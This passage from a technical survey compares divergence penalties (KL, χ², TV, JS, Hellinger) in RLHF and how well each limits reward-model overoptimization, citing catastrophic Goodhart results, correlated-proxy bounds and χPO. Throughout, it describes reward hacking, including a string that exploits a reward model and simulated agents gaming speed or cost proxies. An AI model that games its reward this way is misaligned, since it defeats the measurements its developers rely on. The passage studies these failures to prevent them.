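If all the other responses have the same score, the top-scoring response gets a fixed share of the probability once the gap between its score and theirs exceeds β · [f'(∞) − f'(1)]. This threshold is β log 2 for JS and β for squared Hellinger, forward KL and TV. Under TV, the response gets all the probability as soon as the gap exceeds the threshold. The next table uses the same gap in every row.

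| Divergence | Share at gap 2β, ε = 10^(−6) | Gap for half the policy, ε = 10^(−6) | Gap for half the policy, ε = 10^(−90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV | 1 | β | β |
| JS | 0.84 | 1.10β | 1.10β |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.75 | 1.41β | 1.41β |
| Forward KL | 0.50 | 2β | 2β |
| KL | 7 × 10^(−6) | 13.8β | 207β |
| χ² | 2 × 10^(−6) | 1,000,000β | 10^90 β |

Under KL, a rare response can take over if its score is high enough, but the score gap it needs grows with log(1/ε). Under χ², the gap grows with 1/ε. For the penalties in the first four rows, the gap does not grow as ε shrinks.

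The string that Kwa and colleagues found scored about 1.9 points above the reference's average, or 38β at β = 0.05. If ordinary responses all scored near that average, the optimal policy would write the string more than 97% of the time under forward KL and more than 99.9% of the time under the three bounded penalties. Under KL, its probability would be about 10^(−565). These probabilities are for the exact optima, though, and a training run would be very unlikely to sample the string.

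Ordinary responses can prevent a takeover, but only if they score very close to the string. Under JS, a single response with reference probability q does so if its score is less than β log(1 + q) below the string's. If q is 10%, this margin is about 0.1β.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves the forward KL case for whole strategies instead of single responses. It studies training on tasks whose answers a program can check, where a model may settle on one way of solving problems. If the best strategy leads every other by at least some gap, its share is at least 1 − β(1 − ν)/gap, where ν is its share under the reference. Whether ν is 1% or 10^(−90) hardly changes the bound. Forward KL still preserves more of the other strategies than the bounded penalties do, since a share of 99% requires a gap of about 100β, while 4.6β is enough under JS.

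The penalties can also be compared by finding the rewards that would lead KL to the same policy, which *EMA Policy Gradient* does for several divergences. Training with forward KL is equivalent to training with KL after stretching high scores, while χ² corresponds to compressing them. In the table's example, with a gap of 2β and ε at one in a million, forward KL produces the policy that KL would produce if the gap were 13.8β. For χ², the equivalent gap is only 0.69β. A penalty with a finite slope at infinity therefore has much the same effect as a reward model that exaggerates its highest score.

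### Raising the coefficient

A developer who uses a bounded penalty can raise β until no rare response takes over, but raising β also limits what the policy can learn from the reward model.

With TV, if β is larger than the full range of scores, the policy learns nothing, because no shift in probability improves the objective and the reference is already optimal. At any lower β, whatever probability moves goes to the top-scoring response. So no value of β moves probability from bad ordinary responses to good ones without raising the probability of the string.

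The table compares the other penalties on a prompt where the reference puts half its probability on bad answers, which score 0, and half on good answers, which score 1. A string with a vanishingly small reference probability scores 3. For each penalty, the table gives the lowest β at which the optimal policy's probability of the string still goes to zero as the string's reference probability does, and how often the policy gives a good answer at that β.

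| Divergence | Lowest safe β | Good answers at that β |
|---|---|---|
| TV | 3 | 50% |
| Forward KL | 2.40 | 60% |
| JS | 3.46 | 64% |
| Squared Hellinger | 2.35 | 69% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.01 | 0.020 | nearly 100% |

So a JS penalty strong enough to keep the string rare also prevents most of the improvement that the reward model could produce on ordinary answers. A KL penalty avoids this conflict. At β = 0.5, the policy gives good answers 88% of the time, and the string's probability rises from one in a million under the reference policy to about one in 10,000. With a χ² penalty at β = 0.25, the policy gives no bad answers, the probability of good answers doubles, and the string's probability rises to six in a million.

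The bounded penalty in the last row does nearly as well as KL because its slope at infinity is 100, which makes its takeover threshold for a common gap 100β. Its lowest safe β applies only to extremely rare strings. A string with probability 10^(−6) would receive half the policy's probability at a β of about 0.16. KL is hardly better, since the same string would reach half at about 0.15.

### Why the same β means different things

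Some of the differences above come from comparing penalties at equal β, which is a somewhat arbitrary choice. When scores are close together relative to β, every ratio stays near 1, and only the curvature of f at that point matters. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) expands the mirror-image problem in this way, and the same expansion here gives

ρ ≈ 1 + (r − average r)/(β · f''(1)).

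The second derivative f''(1) is 1 for KL and forward KL, 2 for χ², and ½ for JS and squared Hellinger. Matching KL's response to small score differences therefore requires half the β for χ² and twice the β for JS or squared Hellinger. Definitions with other constant factors need different conversions.

Matching the coefficients reduces the differences between the penalties but doesn't remove them. With the earlier gap of 2β, where β is now the KL coefficient, and ε at one in a million, the rare response's share under JS falls from 0.84 to 0.42. Squared Hellinger is exactly at its threshold and gives the response a share of about 0.016, which shrinks toward zero as ε falls. The share under forward KL stays at 0.50, while KL and χ² give 7 and 3 in a million, respectively. TV has no matching coefficient, because its function has a corner at 1 and the optimal policy ignores small score differences.

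### A fixed budget instead of a penalty

Developers can also set a hard limit, D ≤ B, and maximize the score within it. Belousov and Peters note that the penalized and limited problems have solutions of the same form, except that under the limit, β takes whatever value keeps the policy within B. The policy responds differently to the size of the scores under a limit than under a penalty.

Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution under the reference, with standard deviation σ. The 2024 survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* shows that with a KL budget of B nats, the optimal policy raises the average score by σ√(2B). Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, the increase is σ²/β. If all the reward model's scores double, the budgeted policy stays the same, but the penalized policy's average score rises by twice as many standard deviations and its KL divergence quadruples. A budget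 therefore limits how much an extremely high score can change the policy, while a penalty doesn't. With a budget of 1 nat, a response with reference probability 10^(−90) can get at most about 0.5% of the policy's probability. With a penalty, it can get half if the reward model scores it 207β above everything else.

A TV budget of 0.1 caps the damage at 10% of the policy, which no TV penalty can do when all the other responses share one score, since the string then gets either nothing or everything. But the optimal policy spends the whole 10% on the top-scoring response even if it leads by a hair. An earlier review with the same main title, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), describes a classification that captures part of this. An outcome "pops" if its nominal probability is zero and its worst-case probability is positive, and the reverse is "suppressing". TV can do both, while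 KL can only suppress. (KL suppresses only when the budget is large enough for the policy to put everything on the top outcome. With a KL penalty, every response keeps some probability.)

### Adding a little KL or χ² to a bounded penalty

A developer who prefers a bounded penalty for ordinary changes can add a small multiple c of KL or χ² to it. Because KL and χ² have infinite slope at infinity, the combined function does too for any positive c. The earlier proof then applies, and the top-scoring response's share goes to zero as ε does.

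Adding a small amount of KL helps only against astronomically rare responses. A c · KL term raises the gap a response needs to get half the policy's probability by about cβ · log(1/ε). With JS and c = 0.01, the required gap rises from 1.10β to 1.24β when ε is one in a million, to 3.2β when it is 10^(−90), and to 14.5β for the string from Kwa and colleagues. That string leads by 38β when β is 0.05, so it would still take over. Stopping it would require a c of about 0.03.

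Adding c · χ² raises the required gap by about cβ/ε instead. When ε is one in a million, c = 0.00001 raises the gap from 1.10β to 11.1β, not far below what a full KL penalty requires. For the shift onto response C, where the largest ratio was 16, the same term adds 0.00002 to a JS penalty of 0.105.

That safeguard seems to sacrifice very little, but the example has only three responses. Ordinary changes in wording can make a whole response from a language model 10^300 times more likely, and a χ² term penalizes that ratio as heavily as it would for a strange string. Even a tiny multiple of χ² could therefore stop the policy from concentrating on one good phrasing, although the policy could still raise the probability of a whole kind of answer if the wordings within that kind kept their proportions. Huang and colleagues also add KL to χ², but they do it to control ratios near zero. KL has a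 slope of minus infinity at a ratio of zero, so the combined penalty never removes a response completely.

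## How large a reward-model error each penalty can contain

Suppose the reward model is right except on one set of responses, which it scores one point too high. If the new policy gives that set a total probability of m, the policy's average score overstates its true quality by m points. The reference policy gives the set a probability of ε, so the overstatement depends on how far above ε training can raise the set's probability before the divergence reaches its limit.

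Suppose ε is one in a million and a developer allows a divergence of at most 0.1. By the earlier formulas for raising one response's probability from ε to m, m can reach 0.100 under TV but only about √(0.1 × ε), or 0.0003, under χ².

| Divergence, budget 0.1 | Largest error, ε = 10^(−6) | ε = 10^(−12) | ε = 10^(−90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| TV | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
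| Forward KL | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| KL | 0.012 | 0.0047 | 0.0005 |
| χ² | 0.0003 | 3 × 10^(−7) | 3 × 10^(−46) |

In the first four rows, the error depends on the budget and hardly at all on how rare the set is. Under KL, the error shrinks slowly as the set gets rarer, roughly in proportion to 1/log(1/ε). Making the set 10^84 times rarer reduces the error by a factor of 24. Under χ², the error shrinks with the square root of ε.

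However, the same budget is stricter under some penalties than others. For an ordinary prompt with two kinds of answer, each with a reference probability of 50%, a budget of 0.1 lets the policy raise the better kind to 60% under TV, 66% under χ², 72% under KL and 80% under JS. If every budget is set to allow 72%, the largest error at ε = 10^(−6) becomes 0.22 for TV, 0.10 for forward KL, 0.07 for JS, 0.05 for squared Hellinger, 0.012 for KL and 0.0004 for χ². JS now allows a third as much error as TV, whereas it allowed more than TV at equal budgets. KL and χ² still allow the least error, and the gap between them and the other penalties widens as ε shrinks.

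KL contains the error better than TV only when the overrated responses are rare. If the reward model overrates half of all responses, a KL budget of 0.1 lets their probability rise from 0.50 to 0.72, the same 0.22 increase that the matched TV budget allows. For any error between 0 and 1, the change in its average is at most the TV between the policies, which is at most √(KL/2) by Pinsker's inequality. Agrawal and Horel recover this inequality as a special case of a general theory that also covers errors with no upper limit.

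### Errors with no upper limit

Under a total variation (TV) budget of 0.1, a policy can move 10% of its probability onto a response that the reward model overrates by 1,000 points, which adds 100 points of error to its expected reward. If the reward model overrates another response by a million points, the same budget allows 100,000 points of error. Using a smaller budget doesn't cap the error, because a response that is overrated by enough can offset any reduction in probability.

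Agrawal and Horel prove that the same thing happens with every divergence whose slope at infinity is finite. Their main tool is the convex conjugate of f,

f*(u) = the largest value of u · t − f(t) over all t ≥ 0.

It follows directly that u · t ≤ f(t) + f*(u) for any u and t. Now let t be the density ratio ρ(y), let u be s · e(y) + λ for constants s > 0 and λ, and average both sides under the reference policy:

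s · E_π[e] + λ ≤ D_f(π‖π_ref) + E_ref[f*(s · e + λ)].

If the last term is finite for some choice of s and λ, a limit on the divergence also limits the policy's average error. But if f'(∞) is finite and u is larger than it, f*(u) is infinite. This is because, as t grows, f(t) increases by at most f'(∞) per unit of t while u · t increases by u, so u · t − f(t) grows without limit. If the errors have no upper limit, s · e + λ exceeds f'(∞) on some responses for any choice of s and λ, and the inequality doesn't limit the average error. Agrawal and Horel show that no better inequality exists.

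Even if a reward model's errors have a maximum, any useful bound on the damage they cause must depend on that maximum when f'(∞) is finite, and the bound becomes worthless as the maximum grows. TV and JS both have finite f'(∞), so a developer who knows only the variance of the errors on reference responses can't bound the damage under either penalty.

For the other divergences, the growth of f* determines which errors they can contain.

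| Restriction on the policy | f*(u) for large u | What the errors need under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| TV, JS, squared Hellinger, forward KL | infinite | a maximum |
| KL | e^(u − 1) | an exponentially thin tail |
| χ² | u + u²/4 | a finite variance |
| Density ratio of at most K | K · u | a finite mean |

Forward KL belongs in the first row because its slope at infinity is finite.

An exponentially thin tail means that e^(s · e) has a finite average for some s > 0, so the chance of an error above x falls at least as fast as e^(−sx). For χ², the best choice of constants gives

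(E_π[e] − E_ref[e])² ≤ χ² × the variance of e under the reference,

which statisticians call the Hammersley–Chapman–Robbins bound. In the opening example the variance is about ε, so with a χ² of 0.1 the average error can rise by at most √(0.1 × ε), exactly the value in the table.

### Capping the density ratio

The last row of that table replaces the average penalty with a hard rule that no response may become more than K times as likely as it was under the reference. If errors are never negative, the policy's average error is at most K times the reference's. The best-known policy of this kind is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. It samples only from the highest-scoring fraction q of the reference's responses, so K is 1/q. The blog post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* recommends this kind of cap where a KL penalty fails, on the grounds that it still allows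 some real improvement.

The guarantee weakens as K grows. The earlier policy that always gives one of the best 1 in 630,000 responses is a quantilizer, but its guarantee allows an average error up to 630,000 times the reference's, which is too weak to be useful. A small K, however, prevents responses that are rare under the reference from becoming common. With K = 1,000, a correct solution that the reference finds once in a million attempts can appear at most once in a thousand. χ² has a milder form of the same problem, since raising that solution's probability to 10% incurs a penalty of 10,000.

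### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa and colleagues analyze how a KL penalty can fail. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the response's true utility and X is the reward model's error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above x falls more slowly than any exponential, as it does for a power law. They prove that if scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score while its KL divergence from the reference policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

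For a threshold t, the construction raises the probability of scoring above t to c/t, without changing the relative probabilities among responses above t or among those below it. This raises the average score by at least about c, because every response above the threshold scores more than t. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(score > t)). For a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

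For example, suppose the chance of an error above x is x^(−3) for x of 1 or more. Errors above a million have a probability of 10^(−18) and average 1.5 million. Raising their probability to 10^(−5) adds 15 points to the average error and incurs a penalty of 0.0003 nats. Raising the probability of errors above a billion to 10^(−8) adds the same 15 points with a penalty of 0.0000004 nats. If the chance of an error above x were e^(−x) instead, raising the probability of errors above 1,000 to 1% would add 10 points with a penalty of about 9.9 nats, and using a higher threshold would not noticeably reduce the penalty for those 10 points.

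The power law in this example has a finite variance of 0.75, so the χ² penalty contains the error. Any policy that adds 15 points of error has a χ² divergence of at least 15²/0.75 = 300.

To carry the result over to language models, Kwa and colleagues scale the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, which makes the KL between the policies equal to the KL between their score distributions. The opposite result holds for true utility V if it is light-tailed (not heavy-tailed), because a KL near zero then keeps its average near the reference's. The policy therefore gets an enormous score but is about as useful as the model it started from. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

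The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed scores, the reference-average of e^(r/β) is infinite for every β, so the penalized objective has no optimum and the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think the score and the KL would more likely both keep growing, in which case utility might grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that holds KL at a fixed target, because that also limits how much utility can improve.

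### Light tails help if errors are independent

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, Kwa and colleagues find that the KL-penalized optimum behaves well: as β goes to zero, average utility rises without limit, provided that utility itself has none. The reason is easiest to see from the formula for the optimal policy, which multiplies each response's reference probability by e^((V + X)/β). That factor splits into e^(V/β) and e^(X/β). When X and V are independent, the error's factor cancels out of the distribution of V, and utility ends up exactly as it would have after training on the true reward with the same β. The errors use up KL without doing harm. (For this to work at every β, the tails have to be thinner than any exponential. With a merely exponential tail, the averages become infinite once β is small enough.)

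Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues give an example of how it can fail. Let utility follow a standard normal distribution. Let the error be zero for responses with utility outside the range from −1 to 1, and have a standard deviation of 2 for those inside it. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of utility. Yet if one selects for ever higher scores, nearly all the winners are mediocre responses with large errors, and average utility stays bounded. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre responses those near the top of the range reach a high total most easily.)

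Monteiro Paes and colleagues give a formula that also covers dependent errors. The change in true reward after KL-penalized training equals the covariance, under the reference policy, between the true reward and the density ratio e^(r̂/β)/Z. In principle, a developer could estimate this change before training by having both the reward model and a trusted judge score responses sampled from the reference policy. The estimate requires Z to be finite and can reflect only the sampled responses.

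Kwa and colleagues get a similar contrast without KL. Their agent picks at random among responses scoring above a threshold, which makes it a quantilizer whose fraction q shrinks as the threshold rises. With independent light-tailed errors, average utility again increases without limit. With heavy-tailed errors and utility whose tail is sufficiently thinner, average utility returns to the reference's average, because a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. In that case, pushing q toward zero eventually removes any gain in average utility, though a quantilizer with a fixed q keeps its guarantee.

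### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

No reward model strictly has a heavy tail when there are finitely many possible responses, but in practice it matters whether the scores look heavy-tailed over the range a policy could reach. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

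Pythia's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores for Llama's text did too, though with a longer tail on the low side. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous because their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's and an outlier could mean the distribution is heavy-tailed. Llama is a more realistic reference policy than random tokens, so on balance the evidence favors light tails.

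This evidence is limited, though. A sample of 16,000 provides little information about responses rarer than one in 16,000. The string search described earlier reached much further into the tail and found only a modest top score, but a better search might find higher ones. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, and a light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, because heavy tails in utility and error could in principle cancel.

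More recently, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) likewise describes widely used open reward models as often roughly light-tailed on prompts like those they were trained on. Its experiments therefore add heavy tails artificially to the scores of a half-billion-parameter reward model. The penalty it studies is based on Rényi divergence, which for orders a above 1 depends on the reference-average of ρ^a. By Hölder's inequality, a limit on that average contains any error with a finite moment of order a/(a − 1). At a = 2 this is the variance, as for χ². The required order rises as a falls toward 1, reaching 11 at a = 1.1, and the requirement becomes almost as strict as KL's.

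Overoptimization can occur even when reward-model errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that if errors were both light-tailed and independent of utility, their theorem would rule out the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. They suspect that the errors depend on utility, since features that earn undeserved reward may also make a response worse.

### Bounding the reward

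A developer can also prevent extreme errors by limiting each response's score. One way is to replace the score with the Bradley–Terry probability that the response would beat a typical reference response. A 5-point lead over the reference then becomes 0.993 and a 10-point lead becomes 0.99995, so the extra 5 points add only about 0.007.

Bounding the reward works well with KL. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.05, their range is 20β, so the earlier cap of 485 million on the density ratio applies and the optimal policy remains very unlikely to produce the string that the search found. With a TV penalty at the same β, a bounded reward doesn't prevent a takeover. If the string scores 1, the optimal policy still gives it all the probability from responses that score below 0.95.

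TV does provide a guarantee that holds however inaccurate the reward model is. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, a policy within a TV of 0.1 of the reference can't be more than 0.1 worse or better on average. In the earlier examples, a KL budget of 0.1 allowed an improvement of 0.22 on a prompt with two common kinds of answer, but a loss of only about 0.012 from errors on a set of responses with a one-in-a-million probability.

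The limit has to apply to each response's score. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a bounded function to the average score and subtracts a KL penalty. If errors are heavy-tailed, the near-optimal policies again have almost no extra utility. Once the average is high, raising it further barely increases the objective, and the policy can reach the same average with a lower KL through rarer and larger errors.

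Limiting scores can also introduce error. For example, a stock-trading agent's true reward is profit, and financial returns are heavy-tailed. Clipping the rewards would remove the agent's incentive to distinguish a very large gain or loss from an even larger one. This seems less worrying for chatbot responses, since it's hard to see how one answer could be a million times better than another good one. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped score changes to between −1 and 1.

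Averaging several reward models also reduces the error that the penalty has to contain. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the true reward after training on an average of n models approaches the ideal value at a rate of 1/√n. But averaging can't remove an error that all the models share, and in one language-model test, described below, an ensemble improved true reward only slightly.

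### A χ² bound from correlation

The bounds so far require some information about the size of the errors. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a quantity that is easier to interpret, the correlation between the reward model and the true reward on responses from the reference policy. A reward function is an r-correlated proxy if this correlation is r, with r above zero. The paper defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and getting a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. This excludes bad results from optimizing a reward function that is uncorrelated or negatively correlated with the true one. The proxy can still be wrong by any amount on responses that the reference policy never gives.

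Measure both rewards in standard deviations from their averages under the reference policy. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward in these units. The theorem says that

gain in true reward ≥ (g − √(1 − r²) · √χ²) / r.

To prove the theorem, let Z be the standardized true reward and Z̃ the standardized proxy reward. Under the reference policy, Z̃ − rZ has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the earlier χ² inequality, its mean under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). That mean also equals g minus r times the gain in true reward, and rearranging gives the theorem.

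Suppose r is 0.8 and the policy has a χ² of 1, so the proxy gain g can be at most 1 standard deviation. A proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. A proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any improvement, because most of the policy's χ² comes from changes that don't raise the proxy. In general, for the guarantee to be positive, g must exceed a fraction √(1 − r²) of the maximum possible at that χ². This fraction is 60% when r is 0.8 and rises to 95% when r is 0.3. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct, for every r between 0 and 1, a case in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets a positive guarantee.

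Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound to

gain in true reward ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The newer bound comes from splitting the true reward into r times the proxy plus a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. The part of χ² that raised the proxy, g², can't also lower the remainder. In the example with r = 0.8 and g = 0.9, this improves the guarantee from 0.38 to 0.46. But only policies that already had a guarantee get a larger one, because the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases.

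Both bounds use the square root of χ². Doubling a small change to the policy doubles both the proxy gain and √χ², whereas it would quadruple χ². So if a small change gains more proxy reward than it loses to the penalty, extending it increases the net gain, at least until some low-scoring responses reach zero probability. The √χ² penalty still strongly discourages rare responses, but it doesn't by itself keep the policy close to the reference.

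### Why total variation gave way to χ²

*Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier version of the paper, based its theory on total variation (TV). A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of the states it visits and the actions it takes there. Two policies whose occupancy measures are close in TV earn similar returns under any bounded reward function, including the unknown true one. The experiments used KL divergence, which was more stable to compute. Pinsker's inequality bounds TV in terms of KL, so a small KL divergence also guarantees similar returns.

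The new definition of a proxy probably explains the change. The TV guarantee doesn't use the proxy's quality, so it can limit the damage but can't ensure an improvement. It also depends on the largest possible reward difference, while the later version argues that realistic proxies may have arbitrarily large errors in some states. Correlation is defined through variances, and a limit on χ² turns a variance under the reference policy into a bound under the new policy. Kwa and colleagues had meanwhile observed that their objection to KL also applies to occupancy measures.

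Switching from actions to occupancy measures makes no difference for language models. Laidlaw and colleagues show that when a model receives a prompt and writes one response, every f-divergence between occupancy measures equals the usual one between response distributions. The practical recommendation for RLHF is therefore just to replace KL with χ².

### Experiments with known true rewards

The earlier version tested its method on simulated tasks where the true reward is known but hidden from the agent. In the traffic task, the agent controls some of the cars merging onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true reward is short commutes, so the agent can exploit the proxy by stopping its cars on the ramp to keep highway traffic moving fast. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient, and the proxy measures treatment cost instead of health risk. In the pandemic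 task, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out political cost. The reference policies imitated standard controllers or, for the pandemic, a mix of hand-written and real government strategies. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Policy | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −72.6 | −12.3 |
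| Proxy, no penalty | −57.4 | −599 | −29.6 |
| KL on actions, best coefficient | −1.33 | −73.4 | −12.2 |
| KL on occupancy, best coefficient | −1.25 | −48.9 | −11.7 |
| KL on occupancy, coefficient chosen without the true reward | −1.25 | −182 | −11.9 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −43.4 | −2.65 |

Without a penalty, the agents hacked the proxy in all three tasks. Penalizing KL between occupancy measures worked better than penalizing it between actions, most clearly in the glucose task. But those results use the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, which a developer couldn't know. The paper also tested a rule that picks the coefficient at which the divergence drops most sharply. This rule worked in the traffic and pandemic tasks. In the glucose task, it produced a policy far worse than the reference policy, which is reward hacking by the definition in the later version.

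These numbers compare two places to apply KL, so they don't show how χ² compares with KL. The later version makes that comparison and adds a language-model task. Laidlaw and colleagues report that χ² gave more stable results across coefficients and often a higher true reward.

Liu and colleagues retested the method on the same kinds of task, including one in which a 70-million-parameter language model supplied the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model supplied the true reward. They found that policies trained with the χ² penalty still visited states that the reference never did, which in theory should make the penalty infinite. This happened because the second network, which estimates the density ratio, received too few updates and underestimated very large ratios. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced the visits. Their own method, which maximizes the sharper bound, had the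 best worst-case reward, but that measure excludes trajectories containing any state the reference never visits, and no guarantee applies to those trajectories.

With a language model, a developer can compute the density ratio of any sampled response directly, so this failure need not occur. Another problem would remain even with perfect estimates. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) trained three agents in each of several small grid worlds. One agent was safe, one hacked the observed reward and one learned from the true reward. In many cases, no coefficient on an occupancy penalty would rank the third agent above the other two.

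Suppose the good agent earns 1 point more than the safe one in observed reward, at a divergence of 1, and the hacking agent earns 5 points more, at a divergence of 3. The good agent beats the safe one only if the coefficient is below 1, and it beats the hacking one only if the coefficient is above 2, so no coefficient ranks it first. The test ranks only three fixed policies, and some other policy might do well under the same penalty. Still, a divergence measures only how far a policy has moved, and a real improvement can require moving a long way.

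## Coverage and guarantees against overoptimization

The bounds so far assume that the reward model's errors are known. Developers influence those errors mainly by collecting more comparisons, which make the reward model more accurate on the reference policy's responses. A χ² penalty ensures that this extra accuracy carries over to the new policy. With a TV or JS penalty, it may not carry over, and training can produce a policy much worse than one that the data cover well.

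### How well the data cover a policy

The coverage coefficient of a policy is its average density ratio,

C^π = E_π[ρ] = Σ_y π(y)² / π_ref(y) = 1 + χ²(π‖π_ref).

The coefficient C^π is 1 for the reference policy, 3.3 for the earlier shift onto response C, and 100 for a policy that samples only from the best 1% of the reference's responses. As a rough rule, n responses drawn from the reference are as informative about π's average reward as n/C^π responses drawn from π.

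A policy that always gives one particular 300-token answer might have a coverage coefficient of 10^90, but the coefficient is only 1/p if the policy always gives one kind of answer and keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities for the different wordings. Here p is the probability that the reference policy gives that kind of answer. Bounds based on coverage are therefore useful for choosing between kinds of answers, but not for settling on a single wording.

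Such bounds usually concern regret, which is the average true reward of a comparison policy π* minus that of the learned policy π̂. In a single-policy guarantee, the bound depends on the coverage coefficient of π* alone. Huang and colleagues describe this as the gold standard for learning from a fixed dataset. Because the reference policy has a coefficient of 1, such a guarantee also ensures that the learned policy is never much worse than the reference. An all-policy guarantee depends on the largest coefficient among all the policies the learner might have chosen. Even a learner that maximizes the reward model with no penalty has this kind of guarantee, but it is useless when the largest coefficient is 10^90.

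A KL penalty narrows the set of policies that the learner is likely to choose, but coverage can be terrible even if it is required only for policies within some KL distance of the reference. For example, the earlier 1-nat budget let a policy give a response with probability 10^(−90) under the reference half a percent of the time, which results in a coverage coefficient of 2.5 × 10^85.

This matters for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits a policy to the comparisons under an implicit KL penalty, without training a separate reward model. Huang and colleagues cite *Understanding Preference Fine-Tuning Through the Lens of Coverage* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) among the works showing that the amount of data DPO needs depends on all-policy coverage. They add that single-policy guarantees are easy to get if the learner can also collect new feedback during training.

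### Carrying accuracy over to a new policy

Let e(y) = r̂(y) − r(y) be the reward model's error. Comparisons determine scores only up to a constant, so we can choose the constant that makes e average zero under the reference. Let v be the average of e² under the reference. Fitting the reward model makes v small, and with n comparisons v shrinks roughly as 1/n if the network can represent the true reward.

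The average error under a new policy is an average under the reference weighted by the density ratio. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the average of a product by the root-mean-squares of its factors, then gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[ρ · |e|] ≤ √E_ref[ρ²] · √E_ref[e²] = √(C^π · v).

This is a slightly different form of the earlier χ² inequality. The bound depends only on the coverage coefficient and v, which shrinks with more data, so at any fixed χ² the error under the new policy goes to zero as v does.

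No such bound holds for TV or JS. In the earlier example, where the reward model is one point too high on a set of responses with reference probability ε, v is about ε. As ε shrinks, v goes to zero, but the largest possible average error within a fixed TV or JS limit barely changes. Within a fixed KL limit, this error does go to zero, though much more slowly than under χ².

Errors of this kind are hard to avoid, because if the reference model produces any response from a given set less than once in n samples on average, n comparisons may easily include none from that set.

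### Pessimism

The standard remedy for overoptimization in offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed dataset, is pessimism. The learner judges each policy by a low estimate of its reward, especially when the data cover that policy poorly. A χ² penalty does this automatically.

Suppose training chooses π̂ to maximize E_π[r̂] − β · C^π, which is the χ²-penalized objective up to a constant. For any positive β, √(v · C) is at most βC + v/(4β). Combining this with the Cauchy–Schwarz bound gives

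E_π̂[r] ≥ E_π̂[r̂] − β · C^π̂ − v/(4β).

The right-hand side is the training objective minus a constant, so the objective is a conservative estimate of the true reward. Because π̂ maximizes this objective, its value is at least as high as that of π*. The reward model can underrate π* by at most √(v · C^π*), and therefore

regret ≤ √(v · C^π*) + β · C^π* + v/(4β).

The bound no longer depends on the coverage of the learned policy, which makes this a single-policy guarantee. With the best β, the bound is 2√(v · C^π*). For a comparison policy that samples from the best quarter of the reference's responses, C^π* is 4, so if v is 0.0001, the learned policy is at most 0.04 points worse than the comparison policy.

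A TV penalty can't replace χ² in this argument. The penalty for moving all of the policy's probability to an overrated response is at most β, while the overestimate can be as large as the full range of rewards, R. The objective is therefore a conservative estimate only if β is at least R, and with β that large, the reference is already an optimal policy.

A bounded divergence can support the guarantee if its slope at infinity is large enough. Huang and colleagues prove one for a smoothed version of the penalty,

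E_π[π / (π_ref + hπ)], with h > 0.

Apart from a constant, this is a bounded f-divergence with f(t) = t²/(1 + ht), whose slope at infinity is 1/h. The theorem holds for any h up to β/(8R). The coefficient times the slope is then at least 8R, so no score within the allowed range is high enough to make a rare response dominate the policy. TV and JS fail because their slopes are fixed, so the maximum penalty on a rare response falls as a developer lowers β to learn more from the reward model.

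The learner can also build pessimism into the scores. Suppose it knows a margin b(y) for each response, large enough that r̂(y) is within b(y) of the truth, and it trains on r̂ − b. A similar argument then gives

regret ≤ 2 · E_π*[b] + β · D(π*‖π_ref)

for any divergence D, bounded or not. A string unlike anything in the data would have a large margin, so it would no longer score highly. With such margins, a TV penalty would be perfectly safe. The difficulty is computing them. Huang and colleagues discuss an earlier algorithm of this kind and conclude that nobody can implement its margins faithfully for large language models.

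### χPO and its guarantee

Huang and colleagues turn the χ² argument into a training method called χPO. DPO treats β log ρ as a response's score and adjusts the policy until these scores explain the recorded choices. χPO uses β(ρ + log ρ) instead, a change of one line, and clips the difference between the two scores in each comparison. The new formula corresponds to the penalty

β · (½χ² + KL),

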